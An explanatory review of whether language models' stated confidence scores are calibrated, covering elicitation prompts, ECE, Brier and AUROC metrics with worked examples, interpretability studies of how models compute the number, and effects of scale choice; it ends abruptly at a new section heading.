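# Stated confidence scores from language models: are they calibrated, and do examples in the prompt make them comparable across queries?

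## Stated confidence and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, can answer a question and also write down how likely its answer is to be right. That number is its *stated confidence* (most of the research literature calls it "verbalised confidence"). It is usually a whole number from 0 to 100, and a 90 should mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Getting the number takes an extra line or two in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. This works even with commercial models whose makers expose only the output text, which explains much of its popularity. A model can write "90" under a wrong answer as easily as under a right one, so testing whether the number can be trusted requires collecting many answers scored 90 and counting how many are correct.

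### Asking for the number, and using it

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and put a fairly typical request after each one. The model had to pick one of four letters and give the probability that its pick was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The request explained that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. It also fixed a format that a program can read, so a typical reply is just `{"answer": "A", "probability": 75}`.

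Other requests are looser. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked for an answer and a percentage confidence, and got replies like "D, 90%" with a note that the model might have misread the question. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, labelled only the ends of the scale, "no confidence" and "absolute certainty". Some requests ask for a probability and others for a feeling of sureness. Researchers score both kinds of reply in the same way, although they are not obviously measures of the same thing.

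The simplest way to use a stated confidence score is to decline to answer when it is low. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, studied models that pick the legal holding a court cited. A wrong pick can end up in a court filing, while a needless "none of these" means one extra lookup for a lawyer. When the correct holding was missing from the list, the six ordinary language models in the test, which did not have to state a confidence, still picked a wrong one in 38 to 86% of cases. A method in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) lets the model abstain and also uses stated confidence to filter the material it answers from. The model first writes down a fact it would rely on, with a confidence from 0 to 100, and only facts that clear a threshold go into the prompt for the final answer.

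A low number can also send the case to a person. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe a gate of this kind: software acts on every answer above a threshold, and a human reviewer gets the rest. Where the reviewer's time is the fixed quantity, it makes more sense to rank the answers and start with the least confident, a practice that *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) discusses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports what such a ranking buys for answers to financial questions, as the share of errors that reviewers catch when they can read only 10 to 30% of the output. (The rankings there came from signals other than a stated number.)

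These uses require different things of the score. A ranking works if the doubtful answers come first, whatever their scores. A threshold at 90 works only if the answers above it are right often enough, and it treats a 90 the same way on every question. The problem of *comparability* is whether a 90 on one query means the same as a 90 on another.

### Two other numbers that go by the name of confidence

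Before writing each piece of text (a *token*, often a word or part of one), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *token probability* is the probability it gave to the token it then wrote. For a whole answer, these multiply. If the answer to a question $Q$ consists of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, its probability is

$$P(abc \mid Q) = P(a \mid Q) \times P(b \mid Q, a) \times P(c \mid Q, a, b)$$

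where each factor depends on the question and on the tokens already written. The product describes a particular string of words. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" make the same claim about Australia's capital, yet they share out the probability between them, and Xiong and colleagues object for this reason that token probabilities measure uncertainty about the next token and not the reliability of a claim. It also matters which tokens go into the sum. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged the (logarithms of the) probabilities over the answer itself, the result separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Averaged over the whole output, with its formatting and explanation, it did much worse.

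Agreement among repeated answers measures confidence without access to the model's internals. The evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and counts how many replies match the original. Eight matches out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. This requires ten answers where stated confidence requires one, and a wrong answer still gets a high score if the model consistently repeats it.

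These confidence measures may not all reflect the same underlying quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement and with a classifier that reads the model's internal state, using five small Qwen2.5 models. Raw stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other two (a rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relationship). The models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figure may not hold for large ones. The result is still reason enough to follow the advice of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, that evaluators should always state which signal they are testing.

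### Worked examples and rubrics

A bare request leaves the model to decide for itself what an 80 is. There are two common ways to tell it. A *worked example* is a sample question and answer, placed in the prompt with a confidence, a score or an outcome attached:

> Example 1. What is the capital of Australia? Canberra. Confidence: 98. Example 2. How many people lived in Bruges in 1400? About 45,000. Confidence: 35. Now answer this one in the same way: which metal has the highest melting point?

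Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tried prompts with one example of an answer and its confidence score, and prompts with five, chosen so that their scores covered roughly the whole range. An example can instead show whether the answer was correct ("Sydney. This was wrong."). According to *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026), including a few correct and incorrect predictions is meant to let the model gauge its own performance.

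A *rubric* is a set of written criteria that say what each score stands for:

> Score this summary from 1 to 10. 10: every main point, no errors. 7: one minor point missing. 4: a main point missing, or a factual error. 1: the summary is about something else.

The three labels in the *Confidence Bench* request (certain, coin flip, random guess) are a very small rubric for confidence. But rubrics are mostly used when a model works as a *grader* and scores a text it did not write. A grading prompt can also include worked examples, called *scored reference examples*, which are texts shown with their scores to fix the meaning of the scale.

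Stated confidence is the probability that an answer is right. Anyone with the answer key can check it by taking a hundred answers stated at 80% and counting whether about eighty are right. A grader's score of 8 out of 10 for a summary can't be checked this way, because it isn't the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't. A grader could instead be asked for the chance that an editor would publish the summary unchanged. That estimate would be checkable, but it would measure something different from the original score, and dividing the 8 by ten would not produce it.

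### Calibration, and three ways to score it

For each answer $i$, checking stated confidence requires the confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most existing benchmarks already supply both. Evaluators must also decide how to score cases such as refusals. Dropping refused questions gives an unfair advantage to models that refuse the hard ones, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence.

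Stated confidence is *calibrated* if, among all answers with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is right, and this holds for every value of $c$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If a model's stated confidence is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at a confidence of 70 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so no test can show that 70 was the correct confidence for it.

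Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. It might have stated a confidence of 90 on every answer, 70 on every answer, or 95 on each of the seven right answers and 60 on each of the three wrong ones.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the most common measure. It sorts the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

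$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gets seven of ten answers right and states 90% confidence in all of them, the answers form one group, and ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If it states 70% for all ten, ECE is 0. If it states 95% for the seven right answers and 60% for the three wrong ones, there are two groups, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.60. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215.

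The *Brier score* skips the groups and takes the squared difference between confidence and outcome for each answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. If it states 90 for every answer, each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. If it states 70 for every answer, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. If it states 95 for the right answers and 60 for the wrong ones, the score is (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.36)/10, or about 0.11.

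The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks. A formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty is a *scoring rule*, and it is *proper* if nobody can lower their expected penalty by stating something other than what they believe. (It is strictly proper if the honest number is the only one that does best.) To see that the Brier score qualifies, suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$. The expected penalty is

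$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

and the only part the model can influence, $(q-p)^2$, is smallest when $q = p$. Leaving out the square would ruin this. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70 and only 0.30 by saying 100, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer, bet that the right one carries the higher number, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. By the usual convention, a tie counts as half a win:

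$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If every answer has the same confidence, all 21 pairs are ties and AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the right answers have confidence 95 and the wrong ones 60, every pair is in the correct order and AUROC is 1. If one of the wrong answers also had confidence 95, seven pairs would be ties, each counting as half, and AUROC would be 17.5/21, about 0.83.

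| Confidence on ten answers, seven right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All at 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Right answers at 95, wrong ones at 60 | 0.215 | 0.11 | 1 |

Calibration and correct ordering are separate properties. The model that says 70 every time has a perfect ECE, but its number is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model with the 95s and 60s has the worst ECE of the three, yet any threshold between 60 and 95 would separate all its mistakes from its correct answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the same warning about a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that gets everything wrong, states 0% each time and has no calibration error.

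The Brier score rewards both achievements, and Alves and Vermeersch use a standard decomposition to separate them. The score equals a calibration error (like ECE, but with squared gaps), minus resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. With seven right out of ten, that last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all three rows. Saying 90 throughout adds 0.04 of calibration error and has no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.25. The split scores have a calibration error of about 0.11, but their resolution is 0.21, the most it can be, which cancels the accuracy term.

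The accuracy term is also a reason not to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. A model that guesses at random among four options and states a confidence of 25 gets 0.1875, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate for their baseline. That is lower, and so better, than the 0.21 of the model that is right 70% of the time and states 70, even though the guessing model is right far less often.

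This split between the two achievements appears in real data. Alves and Vermeersch had a small model, with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage that contains the answer. It was right about four times in five. Its stated confidence had a respectable-looking ECE of 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57, which is close to guessing. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, using answers with known labels. The classifier's ECE was three times worse, at 0.22, but its AUROC was 0.88. They then measured how many answers could skip review under each score if those answers had to be at least 90% accurate. With the classifier, 85.5% could skip review. With stated confidence, none could, because no threshold met the target. Choosing the score with the lower ECE would therefore have meant choosing the one that was unusable for this task.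 A larger model may well state better numbers, but Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in theirs. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070) but also about half the resolution, so agreement had the better Brier score.

Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the choice of groups. The 0.215 above came from treating the 95s and the 60s separately. If one group runs from 50 to 100, it contains all ten answers, with an average confidence of 84.5 and 70% right, and ECE drops to 0.145 although no answer or confidence score has changed. This happens because slight underconfidence on the right answers cancels part of the large overconfidence on the wrong ones. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that too few groups can hide error in this way.

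Too many groups cause the opposite problem, because each group then holds only a few answers and chance has a large effect. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers a confidence of 70 will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and every other result counts as calibration error. The usual estimate therefore tends to be too high, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the excess can differ between models, which makes comparisons unreliable. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the best number of groups grows with the number of answers, but in practice researchers tend to use 10, 15 or 20. The number of groups can affect the result more than the difference being studied. When Ghosh and colleagues went from 15 groups to 10, the ECE of their internal classifier fell from 0.050 to 0.034 and that of stated confidence only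 from 0.037 to 0.033, so most of the gap between the two disappeared. Models also tend to state round numbers, which makes the problem worse because, as Dai and Wang note, it leaves most of the groups sparse or empty.

Some benchmarks report a variant of ECE under a similar name. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a widely used set of very hard questions, squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. For the ten answers at 95 and 60, this version gives 0.33, while ordinary ECE gives 0.215.

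## How a model arrives at the number it states

A model produces a stated confidence of 90 the same way it produces any other text, by computing which token should come next. To find out what in that computation favours 90 over 60, researchers have altered the internal states of models with public weights while the models were running. The results so far suggest that a model forms some assessment of its answer early on, but processes it a good deal further before stating a number.

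### An assessment that forms before the request

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer passes the next one a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which contain what the model has computed so far. The activations at a token can depend on those at earlier tokens but not later ones. Researchers can therefore test whether a model assesses its answer only when someone requests a confidence score, or earlier.

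*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) ran this test mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, and a request for a confidence rating. Gemma replied with one of several labelled classes, such as "almost certain", without reasoning first. Because the request comes after the line break, it cannot affect the activations there. If those activations already carry a signal that affects the rating, the model must have formed it without being asked.

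One of the team's several interventions at this position was *steering*. They subtracted the average activations on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed other questions. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. Steering at the colon just before the rating also worked, but the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35.

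The clearest evidence came from swapping activations between questions. The team took a question Gemma was confident about and replaced its activations at the line break with those from a question Gemma was not confident about. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping in the other direction raised it, and swapping between two questions with the same level of confidence had no such effect. So the activations at the line break carry information about confidence, not just about the content of the answer. In another experiment, the team replaced the activations of the whole answer with averages, and the stated confidence dropped to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly reversed the drop.

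To test whether the model instead checks the answer a second time when the request arrives, the team used a shorter prompt with a 0 to 9 scale and blocked the final position's access to the question and the answer. The digit changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. When they blocked access to the line break instead, the digit changed in up to 21% of cases. This is consistent with the model looking up an assessment it has already made. But the digit stayed the same in at least 79% of cases, so the information must also travel by other routes. The team describes this lookup as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

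It is less clear what the assessment consists of. One candidate is the token probability of the answer, which the model has already computed. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38.0%. In another analysis in the same paper, the activations explained about 75%, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. They also found that steering the model at the position just before the answer, where it computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating.

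The paper describes the stored signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In its data, though, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with a 0 to 100 scale. It mostly held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. Wiping out the line break alone changed little in that model, apparently because the reasoning text contained the same information in many places. All these experiments require access to a model's weights, so they cover none of the leading commercial models.

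### A loose link between the signal and the number

If a model has an internal signal about its accuracy, the confidence it states might be a readout of that signal. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both the signal and the stated confidence inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method treats a set of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and looks for a *direction*, a weighted sum of the activations, that predicts some quantity.

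They first had each model attempt every question 50 times, which gives a success rate per question, and fitted a direction to predict it. In Qwen2.5-7B the prediction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence at all. They then asked the model to rate its chance of solving each problem, without solving it, and fitted a second direction to predict the stated number. To compare the two sets of weights, $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for confidence, they used the cosine of the angle between them:

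$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions also have a cosine close to 0, so the directions for stated confidence and accuracy are about as related as chance would make them. A single pair of directions could be misleading, because different weightings can pick up the same information. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each quantity and measured the angles between the two groups. The average was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, against about 79 for random groups. Stated confidence could still be related to accuracy, because if questions that score high along one direction also tend to score high along the other, the two readings will agree to some extent whatever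 the angle. But the result does show that the model has no single quantity that serves both purposes. Ghosh and colleagues' finding of a near-zero correlation between stated confidence and a classifier reading the model's internal state, also in small Qwen models, supports this.

Miao and Ungar then added eleven notes to the request, designed to produce anything from very low to very high ratings, and used the difference in activations between high and low ratings of the same question as a steering direction. Adding this direction to the model's activations at varying strengths moved the stated number across most of the scale. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average confidence was 64.7 without steering, 23.1 with strong negative steering and 99.0 with strong positive steering. A direction extracted from mathematics also worked on other subjects. On general-knowledge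 questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 18.7 to 76.2, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 64.0 to 68.8. Since the direction came from notes that told the model how sure to sound, it may be partly a direction for following that kind of instruction. That would also make the stated number less reliable, because an instruction about tone could move it as easily as a change in the odds of success.

They then used the accuracy direction to correct the stated number. For each question, they read the predicted accuracy and steered the model just enough to make it state roughly that figure. ECE on the mathematics problems fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. So the models' activations contained information that could improve their stated confidence. But the prediction came from a probe fitted to questions with known answers, and the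 steering only made the model state the probe's estimate, which anyone with the probe could read without steering the model.

These models rated their chances without first giving an answer, whereas Gemma rated an answer it had already given. The difference matters because an assessment formed after an answer may be more closely tied to accuracy. Miao and Ungar also tried a prompt that combined the rating with solving the problem. The cosine between the two directions, extracted by a slightly different method, was then as low as −0.63, compared with as high as +0.26 for the rating alone. They attribute the change to interference from the model's reasoning. However, the combined prompt printed in their appendix asks for the rating before the solution, so the model would have written its number before doing any reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence that the wording of the task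 affects the link between the directions than that reasoning weakens it.

### Correctness or commitment

A model's stated confidence may track its willingness to answer more closely than its accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the option of declining to answer. Stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline, beyond what token probability predicted, even though token probability was the better guide to whether the answer was right. The researchers concluded that both numbers only partly reflect a richer internal state.

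Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, then set the two targets against each other. A model answered a question and, in a separate request, rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between committing to it, in which case a fictitious user would see the answer, and abstaining, in which case the user would see "I don't know". The model did not know about this choice when it gave the rating. For each set of questions, Kumaran computed how well the rating predicted the choice and how well it predicted correctness, and took the difference:

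$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The study tested four models that answer directly and four that reason first, on up to four benchmarks. The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16. Token probabilities in the models that answer directly had an average gap of +0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in those models, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

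Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness without having any special link to commitment. If it is a noisy estimate of being right, and the model abstains whenever the estimate is below 60, then it predicts abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. Among the models that answer directly, the remainder of the class-based ratings still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). Kumaran takes this as a sign that stated confidence has a separate component that reflects readiness to commit.

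The experiment doesn't fully support that step, because it can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate that the model then acts on. If a model misjudges how good its answer is, and that misjudgment affects both the rating and the later choice, the remainder will predict the choice and not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone reading the number, because in both cases a 95 is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

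In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained two simple classifiers on the activations right after the answer, before the model was given the choice. One predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions the two classifiers learned were nearly at right angles (cosine −0.01). Before the answer, the same method predicted the choice with an AUROC of only 0.68, so most of this signal appears once the model has produced an answer. Kumaran also took a direction specific to stated confidence, removed the part it shares with token probability, and steered the model along the remainder, which changed how often the model abstained.

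Stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance, and in the reasoning models it did better than token probability in four of the seven available comparisons. After a long chain of reasoning, the probability of the final answer token reflects little of the doubt that came up along the way.

When asked in the study to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 4 31B gave 100 on more than 98% of the questions. Every model that answered directly got fewer than half of the benchmark's questions right.

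### What the scale does to the number

A model that almost always writes 100 may still have usable information about its uncertainty that the number doesn't convey. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found signs of this in Qwen3-4B, a small model, using short logic puzzles. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. Is it in the blue one? The right response is uncertainty, which the model could express in words ("it might be"), by replying "I don't know", or with a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when using words, 27% when it could say "I don't know" and 80% when giving a score.

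The team then found twenty internal features that push the model towards expressing uncertainty, and amplified them. This corrected 32 of 34 errors when the model expressed its confidence in words, but only 1 of 241 when it gave a score, because the model already assigned the token "5" a probability of about 0.95 and the amplification could not overcome that. The comparison is slightly skewed against scores because the model never wrote an answer in that condition, so a 5 might also have meant that it was certain the answer couldn't be determined. But the size of the difference suggests that writing a number is a separate bottleneck.

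Dai and Wang studied that bottleneck in six larger models. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which are written to invite common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common scores made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42.1% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100, meaning "absolutely certain", on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

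To see whether a different scale would help, they needed a measure of how well the scores separate right from wrong answers. Their main one is *meta-d′*, which comes from the psychology of perception. Pick a threshold, such as 90% of the way up the scale, and call everything above it high confidence. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that get high confidence and $F$ the share of wrong answers that do. Then

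$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.4. If the two shares are equal, it is 0, and the confidence score carries no information.

Psychologists divide this by *d′*, the same kind of distance for the task itself, such as how well a person can tell two faint sounds apart. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects all the information used in the judgement, and a lower ratio means that it reflects only some of it. People who are better at a task also tend to look more self-aware, and the ratio corrects for that. However, a language model answering exam questions has no obvious d′. Dai and Wang calculate theirs from the same confidence scores, cut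 at a different threshold. Both parts of their ratio therefore come from the same scores, and it is doubtful that it corrects for skill as the original does.

| Model | Commonest score (share of reports) | Right at that score | Ratio, 0–100 | Ratio, 0–20 | Ratio, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
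| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The scales ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, with the same endpoint labels on each. Every model had its best ratio on the 0 to 20 scale. ECE also improved, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. The advantage was the same size when the models sampled tokens more randomly and when the prompt told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster.

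Some of this advantage may come from the threshold. High confidence means a score more than 90% of the way up the scale, which includes only the top score on the scales from 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, the top two on 0 to 20, and the top ten on 0 to 100. A model that often writes 9 out of 10 would just miss the threshold, but the equivalent habit on another scale might put it just above. The improvement in ECE doesn't depend on this threshold, so it is the better argument for the shorter scale.

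Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 did clear damage, lowering the ratio for every model. Someone who understood that 60 now meant "no confidence at all" would express what used to be a 50 as an 80. The models instead kept their scores near the top. Nine tenths of Qwen3-30B's scores fell within a band little more than one point wide, or 3.1% of the available range. This matters when converting scores to a common scale, because a 90 given out of habit on a scale from 60 to 100 converts to a confidence of 75%.

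GPT-5.2 still favored multiples of five when the scale had unusual endpoints, though less strongly. Multiples of five made up 94.2% of its scores on the usual 0 to 100 scale, 76.8% on a scale from 0 to 73, and 58.3% on a scale from 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 possible scores are multiples of five. On that last scale, Qwen3-30B also gave a score well outside the permitted range 21.2% of the time. Dai and Wang found the same preference in the token probabilities behind the scores in two of the models. On the 0 to 100 scale, over 92% of the probability on the five most likely tokens went to multiples of five. They suggest that this is because round numbers are more common in the training text, which is plausible, but they did not measure how common the numbers are.

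There are reasons to be cautious about some of the figures. GPT-5.2 gets 78% on GSM8K, a set that much older models had largely solved, and its accuracies on the three datasets average 79%, while the main results give 81%. When GPT-5.2 states 95, its most common score, it is right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA. All six models show exactly the same two four-point drops at their most common scores, although with a few hundred answers behind each figure, chance alone should have made the drops vary. If the drops are real, they matter for comparability, because the same 95 would mean an accuracy eight points lower on TruthfulQA than on MMLU. It seems wise to wait for a replication before relying on the breakdown by dataset or on the exact advantage of the 0 to 20 scale.

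Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé also found clustering in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, where they had Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. On the film reviews, Qwen used only eight different confidence scores and gave 95 more than half the time. On a scale from 0 to 9, the scores were even more concentrated but about as useful for deciding which answers to discard.

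### Recovering detail from the digits

When a model states only a few distinct scores, a user has few thresholds to choose from. In the film review test, discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to discard 39.7%, because Qwen gave no score that allowed a cutoff in between.

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose to use the probabilities behind the written digits. When a model writes 95, it has also given some probability to an 8 in the first position and to a 0 in the second. Their method replaces each digit with its average, weighted by these probabilities:

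$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The weighted average is 87 for the tens and 4 for the units, so the confidence is 91, although the model wrote 95. Another answer with a written 95 and the same units probabilities, but a higher probability on the 9, would score above 91, so the two answers would no longer be tied.

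The formula is an approximation. The model's units digit depends on its tens digit, so the probabilities for the second position apply only to the tens digit it actually wrote. If the model would have followed an 8 with a 0 and a 9 with a 5, the formula gives a slightly wrong average. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token, but some models write "95" as one token.

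Averaging over the digits the model considered raised the number of distinct scores from Qwen3-32B from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227 across four datasets. In the film review test, the user could now reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers. But the ordering improved only slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly moved, from 0.235 to 0.234. Averaging will not correct a score if nearly all of the digits considered were too high. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

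The wording of the request could also affect the score. Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, varied the prompt for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 randomly chosen factual questions and reports that the scores were highly consistent. This suggests that small changes in phrasing don't greatly alter the scores, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are meaningful, since a model that writes 95 out of habit will do so under either wording. Even if two wordings ranked the answers in the same order, one could produce lower scores throughout, which would be enough to change how many answers clear a threshold of 90.

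## How well stated confidence tracks correctness

Two studies from 2023 seem to disagree about whether stated confidence can be trusted. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities implied by a model's own answers, while Xiong and colleagues found that models were highly overconfident. People who cite these results often overstate what they show.

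In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state probabilities, but Tian and colleagues later simply asked for them. They tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and TruthfulQA. They worried that fine-tuning on human feedback, the training stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, had ruined the calibration of token probabilities. Many of the commercial models did not reveal those probabilities, so the team estimated them from agreement among ten repeated answers. The study therefore doesn't show that stated confidence beats token probabilities read directly from a model.

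GPT-4's stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement on the trivia questions (0.024 versus 0.078), but only a slightly lower one on the science questions (0.201 versus 0.219). On TruthfulQA, stated confidence still had an ECE of 0.350. The study's best-known finding, that stated confidence often halves ECE, depends considerably on a different prompt, which asks for several guesses with a probability for each. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE fell to 0.056 on science and 0.198 on TruthfulQA.

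Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna on commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, ethics and professional knowledge. Agreement among repeated answers outperformed stated confidence in most cases, most clearly in arithmetic. A likely reason these results differ from those of Tian and colleagues is the choice of tasks. A model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it, so agreement doesn't reveal the error, whereas a model that slips in arithmetic often gives a different answer on the next attempt. A score can also be better than the alternative and still be much too high.

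### Fifteen models and one volunteer

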